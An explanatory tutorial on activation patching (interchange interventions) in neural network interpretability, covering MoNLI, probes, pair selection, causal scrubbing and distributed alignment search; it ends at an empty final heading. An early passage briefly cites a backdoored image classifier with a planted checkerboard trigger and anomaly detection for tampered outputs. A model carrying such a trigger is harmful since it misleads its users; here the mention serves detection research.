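# Swapping activations between inputs to test whether they share internal variables

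## What it means for two inputs to share an internal variable

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input (the source), copies some of its activations into a run on another input (the base), and reads the base's output after the change. Much of the literature calls this activation patching; we call it a swap for short. Researchers use swaps to find out whether a network that gives the same or related answers to two inputs uses the same internal computation for both.

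Outputs alone cannot show whether two inputs share an internal variable. Suppose a network has to decide whether one sentence entails another. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and "A man is walking his pugs" entails "A man is walking his dogs". A network that answers "entailment" both times may have worked out how the two nouns in each pair relate and then accounted for whether "not" was present. It may instead have memorised a label for each pair of nouns, with and without "not", or used the rule for one example and memory for the other. Because there are only two possible labels, matching answers are weak evidence that the network reached them in the same way.

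Correct answers are also weak evidence that two inputs share an internal variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that two models can match on every input and output while computing in very different ways. A single model can also reach the same output in different ways for two inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an image classifier that labels one picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane and another because it contains a checkerboard patch, a trigger that an attacker planted during training.

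The difference matters for trusting a model on new inputs, because a good record on old inputs supports a new answer only if the model produces that answer in the same way. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built a research programme on this idea in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The programme aims to flag familiar outputs that arise for unfamiliar reasons, such as a prediction that cameras will show a diamond in its vault when a thief has tampered with the cameras.

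### A task with a known algorithm

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, introduced interchange interventions on sentence pairs like the ones above. Their dataset, MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI), has 2,678 examples. They took sentences from an older collection and replaced a noun in each with a more general or more specific one from the lexical database WordNet. Each replacement gave two examples, one in each direction, with one labeled "entailment" and the other "neutral". In 1,202 examples the replaced word falls under "not", which reverses the direction of entailment. For example, "dance" entails "move", so "not move" entails "not dance".

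A very short algorithm called INFER solves the whole dataset. It first stores the relation between the two nouns in a variable called *lexrel*. The relation is forward if the first noun is the more specific (pugs, dogs) and reverse if it is the more general (plants, flowers). If the sentences contain "not", INFER returns the opposite of *lexrel*; otherwise it returns *lexrel*. A final value of "forward" means entailment, and "reverse" means neutral.

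| Nouns, in order | "Not" present? | *lexrel* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pugs, dogs | no | forward | entailment |
| dogs, pugs | no | reverse | neutral |
| pugs, dogs | yes | forward | neutral |
| plants, flowers | yes | reverse | entailment |

The first and last rows are the two examples from the beginning. Their answers are the same but are computed from opposite values of *lexrel*. Two inputs can therefore share a variable even when its value differs between them.

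To compare INFER with a network, we have to treat INFER as a causal model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable from other variables. In INFER, the mechanism of *lexrel* takes the two nouns, and the mechanism of the answer takes *lexrel* and the presence of "not". An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. For example, we can set *lexrel* to "forward" whatever the nouns are, leave the other mechanisms unchanged, and run the algorithm to its end. This determines what would have happened if *lexrel* had been different, and a swap tests the same counterfactual in the network.

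The network in the 2020 study was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After training only on the older collection, BERT scored 94.4% on the MoNLI examples without negation and 2.2% on those with it, where chance is 50%. It was evidently treating negated sentences as if "not" were absent. After further training on some of the negated examples, it scored 90.0% on others whose nouns had never appeared under negation in its training data. Geiger and colleagues count this as weak evidence that BERT had learned INFER, because no formal link connects success on such a test with any particular internal structure.

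### Where a variable could sit

BERT is a transformer, the architecture that most current language models also use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this version of BERT. Every layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, while the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

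$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes heads and MLP blocks as reading from and writing to it. Their account is about models that generate text, but they note that most of it also applies to models such as BERT, which encode a whole text at once.

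A swap copies activations at a chosen site. The site can be the residual stream at one layer and token position, the output of a single component, or a subspace, which is a set of directions within a vector. Swapping the whole residual stream at one position replaces everything earlier layers have accumulated there and leaves the other positions unchanged. For MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues considered only three tokens: the two nouns and a marker that BERT places at the start of every input. Across twelve layers, this gave them 36 candidate sites.

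### One swap, step by step

In their example, the base is negated and has the nouns "trees" and "elms", and the source has "pugs" and "dogs". The hypothesis is that BERT stores *lexrel* at a particular site, say the second noun's token in layer 3. The experimenter runs BERT on the source and records the vector at that site, then runs it on the base, replacing the vector at the same site with the recorded one. The remaining layers compute as usual and produce a label.

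INFER predicts the label. In the base, trees to elms is a reverse relation, which "not" turns into entailment, so the normal answer is "entailment". The source supplies a forward relation. Setting *lexrel* to forward while keeping the base's "not" should change the answer to "neutral", which is a transferred output. If the source had instead been "plants" and "flowers", also a reverse relation, the answer should have stayed "entailment", which is a preserved output. If the forward-relation source contains no "not", its own answer is also "entailment". Neither original run then produces "neutral", which follows only from combining the source's relation with the base's negation.

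In general, for a site $L$ and any two inputs $i$ (base) and $j$ (source) in a set, the requirement is

$$\mathrm{BERT}_{L(i)\to L(j)}(i) = \mathrm{INFER}_{lexrel(i)\to lexrel(j)}(i).$$

The left side is BERT's label for $i$ after the swap, and the right side is INFER's answer for $i$ after *lexrel* takes its value from $j$. Geiger and colleagues tested only one site in full. The equality held there throughout several groups of examples, the largest with 98 members, but not across the whole dataset.

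### Same site, same form, same use

Two inputs share a variable if the network stores a given quantity for both at the same site and in the same form, and later computation uses it in the same way. Each condition can fail while the others hold.

The 2020 experiments assumed that BERT stores *lexrel* at the same site for every input, but the paper acknowledges that the site might vary. If it does, a swap at a fixed site would copy the wrong vector, even though both runs contain the relation somewhere.

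"Same form" means that a single rule translates vectors at the site into values of the variable, whichever input they come from. If a network encoded a forward relation differently for animals and plants, the layers processing a plant sentence might not be able to use a vector from an animal sentence. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Abstraction*, which sets out the mathematical theory behind these tests, that two inputs can also produce the same vector when the algorithm assigns them different values. In that case, the proposed match between variable and site fails.

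A harder problem is that a swap test may not reveal the form in which a network stores a variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) returned to MoNLI with a method that learns which subspace to swap. It found a subspace where every swap agreed with an algorithm that stores the entailment relation. However, the content of that subspace could be split into two parts, each encoding the identity of one noun, and the relation followed from those identities. Swapping the identities of both nouns changes the label exactly as swapping their relation would, so even a perfect score could not distinguish the two. Inputs that pass the test on MoNLI therefore share information that determines the relation, but they may not share a representation of the relation itself. The same paper also trained a network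 to judge whether two pairs of objects match in being equal or unequal, and there the stored value did not break down into the individual objects.

"Same use" means that the same rule applies, even if its effect on the label differs. The inserted relation should reach the answer unchanged in a base without "not" and reversed in a base with "not". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role. Any change in the output after a swap establishes relevance, but establishing the role requires predicting the specific change beforehand. A related test comes from the philosophy of representation. As Geiger and colleagues summarise it in their 2025 paper, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent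 the property. A swap deliberately causes such an error. The site then carries "forward" while the nouns in the base are still "trees" and "elms", and the label should be wrong in exactly the way INFER predicts.

Two inputs can share a variable even if the model computes it differently for each. A swap at the variable's site cannot show that the computations match, because the experimenter copies only the finished value. In one of ARC's examples, a language model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true, in one case because it takes the first to be true and in another because it takes the second to be true. If the model stores only the fact that at least one is true, and later layers work from that, the two inputs share a variable and a swap between them succeeds. This limits the test's use for anomaly detection, since the unusual part of a computation may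 well be how the model reached the value.

### Why reading a variable is not enough

Probing is an older and less demanding method that doesn't use swaps. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations at one site. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. Geiger and colleagues trained probes for *lexrel* at all 36 sites in BERT. To rule out memorising, they checked that the same small classifier did poorly on random labels. The probes recovered *lexrel* at 34 of the 36 sites, which is almost no help in finding where BERT keeps the variable for later use. The most specific evidence from the probes pointed to the opening marker in layers 3 and 4, where *lexrel* was easy to recover but the final answer was not yet. A sample of swaps across the sites pointed instead to the second noun in layer 3.

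A probe can recover a property that a network does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence-pair classifiers on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes on one of these networks still distinguished past from present in 82.8% of new sentences, compared with 82.9% for a network with ordinary training data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When a network trained on the full data started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%. Something similar could be true of *lexrel*. A vector that identifies both nouns also determines the relation between them, and a probe can learn to extract that relation whether or not BERT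 does.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and swaps on an image model that counts black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, probes on the tokens that cover the shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those tokens left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying one shape's token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two.

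The middle-layer token clearly influences the count but does not seem to store it, although that second result alone might suggest that it does. When Huang and Chang copied the token from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose to two and never to three. If the token had stored a count of three, the answer would have changed to three.

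## Choosing input pairs so that the outcome can tell rival explanations apart

Huang and Chang could rule out a stored count only because they also tried a three-shape source. With the two-shape source alone, the answer "two" was consistent with both a stored count and a token that adds one more shape.

### Preserved and transferred outputs

If two inputs have the same value for the variable, swapping the activations thought to encode it should preserve the output. Otherwise, the swap should produce the output that the high-level model predicts for the new value.

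An unchanged output is poor evidence by itself, because swapping activations at a site the network never uses also leaves the output unchanged. In Huang and Chang's experiments, the last-layer tokens carried the count but didn't affect the answer. If the experimenters had tried only pairs of images with equal counts, those tokens would have looked like the place where the network stores the count.

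A transferred output can also mislead. Shortly before a network gives its answer, some site already holds that answer, so copying the site's activation from any source makes the base run give the source's answer. If the high-level model also predicts the source's answer for every pair the experimenter chose, this site appears to hold whatever variable the hypothesis names.

Using some input pairs where the swap should change the output and others where it shouldn't rules out both an unused site and one that holds the final answer. An unused site fails whenever the output should change, because swapping its activations has no effect. A site that holds the final answer fails when the inputs agree on the variable but have different answers, because the swap changes an output that should stay the same.

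### A sum of three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. One hypothesis is that the network adds X and Y first, stores the result at some site, and then adds Z.

Take the base (1, 4, 2), whose sum is 7, and the source (6, 3, 5), whose sum is 14. If the site holds X + Y, the base run receives 6 + 3 = 9 in place of 5, adds its own Z of 2, and gives 11. Other contents would give other outputs:

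| What the site holds | Output with source (6, 3, 5) | Output with source (2, 3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 11 | 7 |
| X | 12 | 8 |
| Y | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 10 | 11 |
| Y + Z | 9 | 10 |
| X + Z | 15 | 12 |
| the total | 14 | 11 |
| nothing the network uses | 7 | 7 |

With (6, 3, 5) as the source, all eight outputs differ, so a single swap can pick out one row. The source (2, 3, 6) is less informative. Its X + Y is 5, the same as the base's, so an output of 7 fits both a site that holds X + Y and an unused one. An output of 11 fits both a site that holds Z and one that holds the total, because replacing Z alone already produces the source's sum. This source is still useful as a follow-up. If a site gave 11 with the first source because it holds X + Y, it must give 7 with this one, although X, Y and Z have all changed.

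The pair in the original illustration is (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 6) as source, for which the hypothesis predicts 12. An unused site would give the base's total of 6, and a site that holds the total would give the source's 15, so an output of 12 rules out both. However, each number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so a site holding Y + Z or X + Z would also give 12. Geiger and colleagues require the network to match the prediction for all pairs of inputs. An experimenter who can test only a sample of pairs should work out beforehand which rival explanations each pair can distinguish from the hypothesis.

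Some rival explanations can't be told apart by any choice of input pair. Swapping a site that stores X and Y separately gives the same outputs as swapping one that stores their sum, because swapping both numbers also swaps the sum. The MoNLI subspace that held the identities of two nouns posed the same problem. Similarly, a site large enough to carry all three numbers will always transfer the source's answer, whether or not it stores their total. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found that the total passed the swap test at every layer of a GPT-2 model trained on such sums, even in layers where the three numbers were still separate. To settle such cases, the experimenter has to swap smaller sites and see, for example, whether part of the supposed X + Y site can change X alone.

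### Tasks with only two answers

In the sum, the prediction can be a number that neither original run produced. MoNLI has only two labels, but the prediction can still differ from both original outputs if they are the same. For example, the negated base with "trees" and "elms" has the answer "entailment". The table shows what a swap would give with two sources that use "pugs" and "dogs", one without "not" (whose answer is "entailment") and one with it (whose answer is "neutral").

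| What the site holds | Source without "not" | Source with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| the relation between the nouns | neutral | neutral |
| whether "not" is present | neutral | entailment |
| the final answer | entailment | neutral |
| nothing the network uses | entailment | entailment |

Swapping from the source without "not" can rule out that the site holds the final answer, because a site holding it would leave the output at "entailment". This swap can't show whether the site holds the relation or the presence of "not", since changing either one reverses the label. Swapping from the source with "not" distinguishes those two, but can't distinguish the relation from the final answer. Both swaps are therefore needed to give each explanation a different pattern of results. Randomly chosen pairs are less efficient. If half the inputs have a forward relation and half a reverse one, a random pair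 agrees on the relation half the time, and an unused site passes all of those tests because no change in output is expected.

### What should differ between the two inputs

A swap can only reveal sites whose contents differ between the inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swaps between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that represent that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing in both runs.

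The same article considers possible sources for a much-studied prompt in which John and Mary went to the store. The prompt ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Suppose a site holds either the name Mary or the fact that the answer is the second name in the list. A source that lists John and then Mary but has Mary as the giver can't distinguish these hypotheses. Its answer is John, the first name, so both hypotheses predict that the base will now give "John". If the source instead lists Mary first and still has Mary as the giver, the answer is again John, but John is now second. Swapping in the activation from this source should change the base's answer to "John" if the site holds the name, but leave it at "Mary" if the site holds the position.

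Multiple-choice questions allow an even clearer separation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example in which the base input asks for the colour of coconuts and labels its four options X, C, P and A, with the correct one second. The source input labels its options K, B, Q and D, with the correct one fourth. If the site holds the position of the correct option, the model should answer the base question with A, the fourth label. An answer of C would mean that the swap had no effect, and D would mean that it had carried over the source's label.

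For a preservation test, the two inputs should have the same value for the variable being tested and differ in everything else. The source (1, 4, 9) has the same X + Y as the base (1, 4, 2), but it also has the same X and the same Y, so an output of 7 after the swap would fit a site holding any of the three. If the source is (3, 2, 9) instead, a site holding X + Y would still give 7, while one holding X would give 9 and one holding Y would give 5.

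According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, swapping activations is most informative when the inputs differ in a controlled way.

A narrow difference between the inputs makes it easier to tell what a site responds to, but leaves the rest of the hypothesis untested. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow differences for exploring a network. For confirming an explanation, they recommend a wide range of inputs that together change every variable in the hypothesis.

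In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate variables and mechanisms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the source largely defines the task. If the source replaces a name in the milk sentence with a random one, the swap tests how the model prefers the right name to an absent one, not how it chooses between John and Mary. To make results comparable, they fix a set of sources for each base, including some that keep the correct answer and some that change it. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) was built on the benchmark and kept the fixed pairs.

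Muratore and Mathis pair prompts at random within a comparable group instead of using a curated list. Given the same amount of data and training, their method performs about as well on the benchmark as one trained on curated pairs. This suggests that random pairs can be enough to find a site, but interpreting the site still requires chosen pairs. For sums of numbers from 1 to 10, two random inputs agree on X + Y only about 7% of the time, so a random sample would include very few preservation tests.

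### Controls, and inputs to leave out

The test should include some pairs for which the swap is expected to have no effect. Muratore and Mathis use prompts that ask about different attributes of the same kind of thing, such as a city. Swapping a site that holds the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answer to a question about the language. If both answers change, the site probably holds more than the continent, perhaps the city's identity. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends swapping unrelated states as a control and repeating the test on families of prompts that were not used to find the site.

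Running each pair in both directions, as Pîslar and colleagues do, is worthwhile because it can detect when the network uses a variable for one input but not the other. Suppose X + Y is present in both runs, but the network uses it to compute only the first answer and recalls the second from memory. Copying X + Y into the first run changes the output as predicted, while copying it into the second does nothing. Testing only the first direction would suggest that both inputs use the variable. In the sum example, the reverse swap doesn't help separate the rival explanations, because the two predicted outputs always have the same total as the two original sums.

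The network should also answer both inputs correctly before the swap. If it gives 8 for (1, 4, 2), there is little reason to expect 11 afterwards, and if it gets the source wrong, the site may contain the wrong value. Mueller and colleagues ask for good performance on both bases and sources. Among their models, GPT-2 small correctly completes 92% of the sentences like the one about John and Mary but correctly answers only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions, so failed swaps on those questions would be weak evidence about any hypothesis. Excluding inputs that the network gets wrong limits the conclusion to those it gets right. Muratore and Mathis avoid this limit by taking the expected answer from the model's own output, whether or not it is correct. On science questions, their method tracked the model's answers better than one trained on the correct answers.

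Finally, a swap at a given token position makes sense only if the token there plays the same role in both inputs. In their sentence experiments, Geiger and colleagues inserted padding tokens wherever a sentence lacked an adjective or a negation, so that every noun and verb kept its position. Mueller and colleagues chose names that each model treats as a single token. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, has to compare preferred and rejected answers of unequal length, so it copies activations only at positions that both answers have. This makes the swap possible, but the words at a given position may still be unrelated.

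### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, extends the preservation test to a whole network. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as a graph of variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. In a single run, the procedure then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

For the sum X + Y + Z, the reference input might be (1, 4, 2). The X + Y site receives its activations from a random input with the same X + Y, such as (2, 3, 6), and the Z site from one with the same Z, such as (9, 7, 2). Everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis receives activations from an arbitrary input. If the hypothesis also specifies how the network computes X + Y, the procedure repeats these steps inside that computation, taking X from another input where it is 2 and Y from one where it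 is 3. The output should still be 7.

Replacing activations in the rest of the network as well usually exposes a false hypothesis that places X + Y at the unused site. If the experimenter swaps only that site, the real carrier of X + Y remains intact elsewhere and keeps the output at 7. Causal scrubbing also replaces whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, which here includes the real carrier. The carrier therefore receives arbitrary activations, and the output usually changes.

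Redwood Research prefer to replace a part's activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because they are testing the claim that the part carries no relevant information about the current input. Setting the part to zero would instead test whether the network can work without the part's usual activations.

One test of the method used a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% matches the original network's performance, and 0% matches its performance when the labels are shuffled. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. Another test used a two-layer language model and examined induction, the tendency to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A simple explanation scored 35%, and one with additional pathways scored 86%.

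These scores are hard to compare because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, giving it more chances to fail. A hypothesis that every part stores its entire input permits no replacements, so it scores 100% while explaining nothing. Some months later, Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but came to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models.

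Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose a network should compute whether two random bits differ but always returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. To test the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random. The network is still wrong half the time, so the average error is unchanged, although half of the individual outputs have changed. Comparing outputs one by one would reveal that the hypothesis is false.

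If two properties always occur together in the dataset, they permit the same replacements, so the test can't show which one the network uses. If no other input has exactly the same value of a variable, there is nothing to swap in. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve behaviour, so it never checks whether a different value produces the predicted change. A reader suggested adding swaps that should change the output. The causal scrubbing team replied that these might put the network into states it never normally enters, so even a correct hypothesis could fail. The experimenter can reduce that risk by choosing values that also occur together in ordinary inputs. In the main example, the swap combines X + Y = 9 with Z = 2, and these values also occur together in the ordinary input (6,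 3, 2).

### Noising and denoising

Many experiments start from a clean input, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a similar corrupted input, which does not. For example, the clean input "The Colosseum is in" should lead to "Rome", and the corrupted input "The Louvre is in" to "Paris". Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. To test whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it, noising replaces them with activations from the corrupted run.

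Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different results, and use a circuit in which component C combines the signals from A and B to explain why. The table lists the components that affect the output when the experimenter swaps them one at a time.

| How C works | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

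If C needs signals from both A and B, corrupting A stops C, but restoring A while B remains corrupted does not reactivate it. If either signal is enough, restoring A reactivates C, but corrupting only A has no effect because B still activates C. A component can therefore contribute to the behaviour but look unnecessary, as also happens when a backup compensates for its loss.

Sufficiency is also easy to over-interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Denoising only the neuron restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean activation already contains the results of every earlier step. Denoising only the head does not restore "Prize", even though the circuit depends on the head.

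A swap between two ordinary inputs acts as noising for the base's answer and as denoising for the source's. If swapping from (6, 3, 5) into (1, 4, 2) gives 11, the site's original contents were necessary for the base's answer of 7, but the copied contents were not sufficient to produce the source's answer of 14. A site holding X would lead to the same two conclusions but give an output of 12, so only the exact output shows which of the two variables the site holds.

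## Finding the place to swap and scoring the swaps

In the sum example, the experimenter started with a site and tested what it held, but with a real network they usually start with a variable and have to find the site. The site must be large enough to hold the variable but small enough that swapping it leaves the rest of the computation alone. The experimenter also needs a score that summarises thousands of swaps and a way to tell whether that score is high.

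### Whole vectors, single components and subspaces

The largest site in common use is the whole residual stream vector at one layer and token position. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) describes the residual stream as a bottleneck, because anything in the input that affects the output must be present at some token position in every layer. Swapping the vectors at every position in a layer therefore always includes the variable. But the rest of the run then repeats the source's run, so the swap always gives the source's answer and shows nothing about the variable.

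Swapping a single position is more informative, but it can miss the variable because information moves between tokens. Arora and colleagues traced this movement in Pythia-1B, a small language model, with the sentence "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The model should continue with "any", which the word "No" permits. The information about negation moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and to "landed" in the later layers. A swap at "has" could therefore succeed in one layer and fail in another.

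Swapping a whole vector also moves a lot besides the variable. Muratore and Mathis consider this a crude test, since researchers expect one residual stream vector to hold more variables than it has dimensions. If the swap works, the variable is probably somewhere in the vector, but the vector also holds much else that could have produced the same output.

Swapping the output of a single attention head or MLP block replaces only what that component adds to the residual stream, and leaves what earlier layers wrote as it was in the base run. This can show which component supplies a variable, but it can miss a variable that several components supply together. Suppose three heads each add 2 to some coordinate when a relation is forward and 0 when it is reverse, and later layers treat any total above 3 as forward. Swapping one head's output from a reverse source into a forward base lowers the total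 from 6 to 4, which doesn't change the answer. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore show no effect, although all three carry the relation. A component can also carry more than the variable being tested, for example if a head copies everything the network has stored about a noun.

A subspace swap changes a vector along some directions and keeps the rest. It can pick out a variable that is spread over many neurons, even if those neurons also help store other variables. The main difficulty is choosing among infinitely many directions. A search may find a direction that changes the output but doesn't normally carry the variable. One example is a dormant pathway, which is a direction that stays constant across ordinary inputs. A subspace also misses variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Muratore and Mathis nevertheless use only linear maps, because a successful non-linear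 alignment is weaker evidence.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) compares several kinds of site in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, on multiple-choice questions about colours. It looks for two variables, the position of the correct option and its label, and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. A method that selects individual neurons reached an average of 72%. The same method reached 76% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. It reached 86% with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Directions learned specifically for the two variables did best, at 90%.

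### Distributed alignment search

A tiny network shows why individual neurons can be the wrong units. Geiger and colleagues use it to introduce distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learned the directions in the last comparison. The network has two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it computes "$p$ and $q$" with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.$$

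It answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. This happens only when both inputs are true, and the sum is then 1.88.

In one example, only $q$ is true in the base, and both $p$ and $q$ are true in the source. If $h_1$ held $p$, swapping it should change the base's answer to "true". But the swap combines the source's $h_1$ of 0.60 with the base's $h_2$ of 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 leaves the answer "false". The network keeps $p$ and $q$ separate, but along directions 20 degrees from its neuron axes. Rotating the hidden vector by 20 degrees turns its two coordinates back into $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and then rotating back gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true", as predicted.

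DAS learns such a rotation for a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The experimenter first chooses a layer, a token position and a number $k$ of coordinates to swap, and then repeats these steps over many pairs:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record their vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen place.
2. Multiply both vectors by the same rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
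4. Multiply the result by $R^{-1}$ to rotate it back.
5. Put this vector into the base run and let the remaining layers compute the output.
6. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer.

If $D_k$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new vector is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(D_k R h_s + (I - D_k) R h_b\big).$$

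Cross-entropy measures the disagreement in the last step. When the high-level model predicts a single answer $y^*$, this is $-\log p(y^* \mid h')$, which is small when the network gives that answer a high probability. Training changes only $R$, and the network's weights stay frozen. To look for two variables at once, the experimenter gives each its own block of rotated coordinates and can take the blocks from different source inputs.

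With $k = 1$, the rotation reduces to a single direction $a$ of length 1, and the swap becomes

$$h' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a,$$

where $b$ and $s$ are now the base and source vectors. Take $b = (2, 1)$, $s = (1, 8)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. Along $a$, the base has the value $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$ and the source has $1 \times 0.6 + 8 \times 0.8 = 7$. The difference is 5, so the swap adds $5a = (3, 4)$ to the base and gives $(5, 5)$. This vector has the source's value of 7 along $a$. At right angles to $a$, in the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$, it keeps the base's value of $-1$. Its first coordinate is 5, although neither original vector had a value above 2 there, so a subspace swap can give individual neurons values that they had in neither run.

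Arora and colleagues use this form for grammatical features with two values, such as singular and plural. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to multilingual models.

### Learning the size of the subspace

In DAS, the experimenter has to choose $k$ by hand. A vector with 4,096 coordinates allows thousands of choices, each of which would need its own training run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1,

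$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - l}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{u - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $l$ and $u$ are learned boundaries. The swapped coordinate is a mixture, with a share $m_i$ from the source and $1 - m_i$ from the base. Training starts with a large $\beta$, which makes the boundaries gradual, and lowers it step by step. With boundaries at 0 and 3.5, for example, coordinates 3 and 4 have weights of 0.59 and 0.37 when $\beta$ is 1, but 0.99 and 0.01 when $\beta$ is 0.1. For the final test, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so each coordinate comes entirely from one run.

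Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to answer "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. One hypothesis was that Alpaca stores whether the amount is above the lower price and whether it is below the upper one. Boundless DAS found a good match for these two variables at a token shortly after the amount, around layer 10, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the vector's dimensions. However, the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, so the search had a very large range of rotations to choose from.

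### Relations, or the items they relate

The first real test of DAS used a task about equality between objects. The network receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are "true", and (A, B, C, C) is "false". Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a random vector and trained a network with three hidden layers until it was always right, even on vectors it had never seen. The natural high-level model computes two intermediate variables, each representing whether the objects in one pair are equal, and then compares them.

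DAS matched this model perfectly in the first hidden layer, with 8 of 16 dimensions for each variable. An exhaustive search through groups of individual neurons reached 60%. The best DAS score for the same variables fell to 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third, probably because the network had largely combined the two relations into its answer by then.

Geiger and colleagues tested whether the first-layer subspace held the relation itself or the objects. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside that subspace to find a smaller part that behaves like the identity of the first object alone. Suppose the first pair is (A, B) in the base and (B, C) in the source. Both pairs are unequal, so swapping a subspace that stores only the relation changes nothing. Copying only the first object produces (B, B), which is equal, so the answer should flip.

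The second rotation scored 50–51% on the equality task, which is about chance, and 97–98% on MoNLI, where the subspace held the identities of the two nouns.

The equality result is the less certain of the two because it rests on a failed search, and a search can fail when the identities are present but in a form that a rotation cannot separate. The same search succeeded on MoNLI, so the method can find identities. All these scores come from the pairs used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three training runs.

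### Alternatives from 2026

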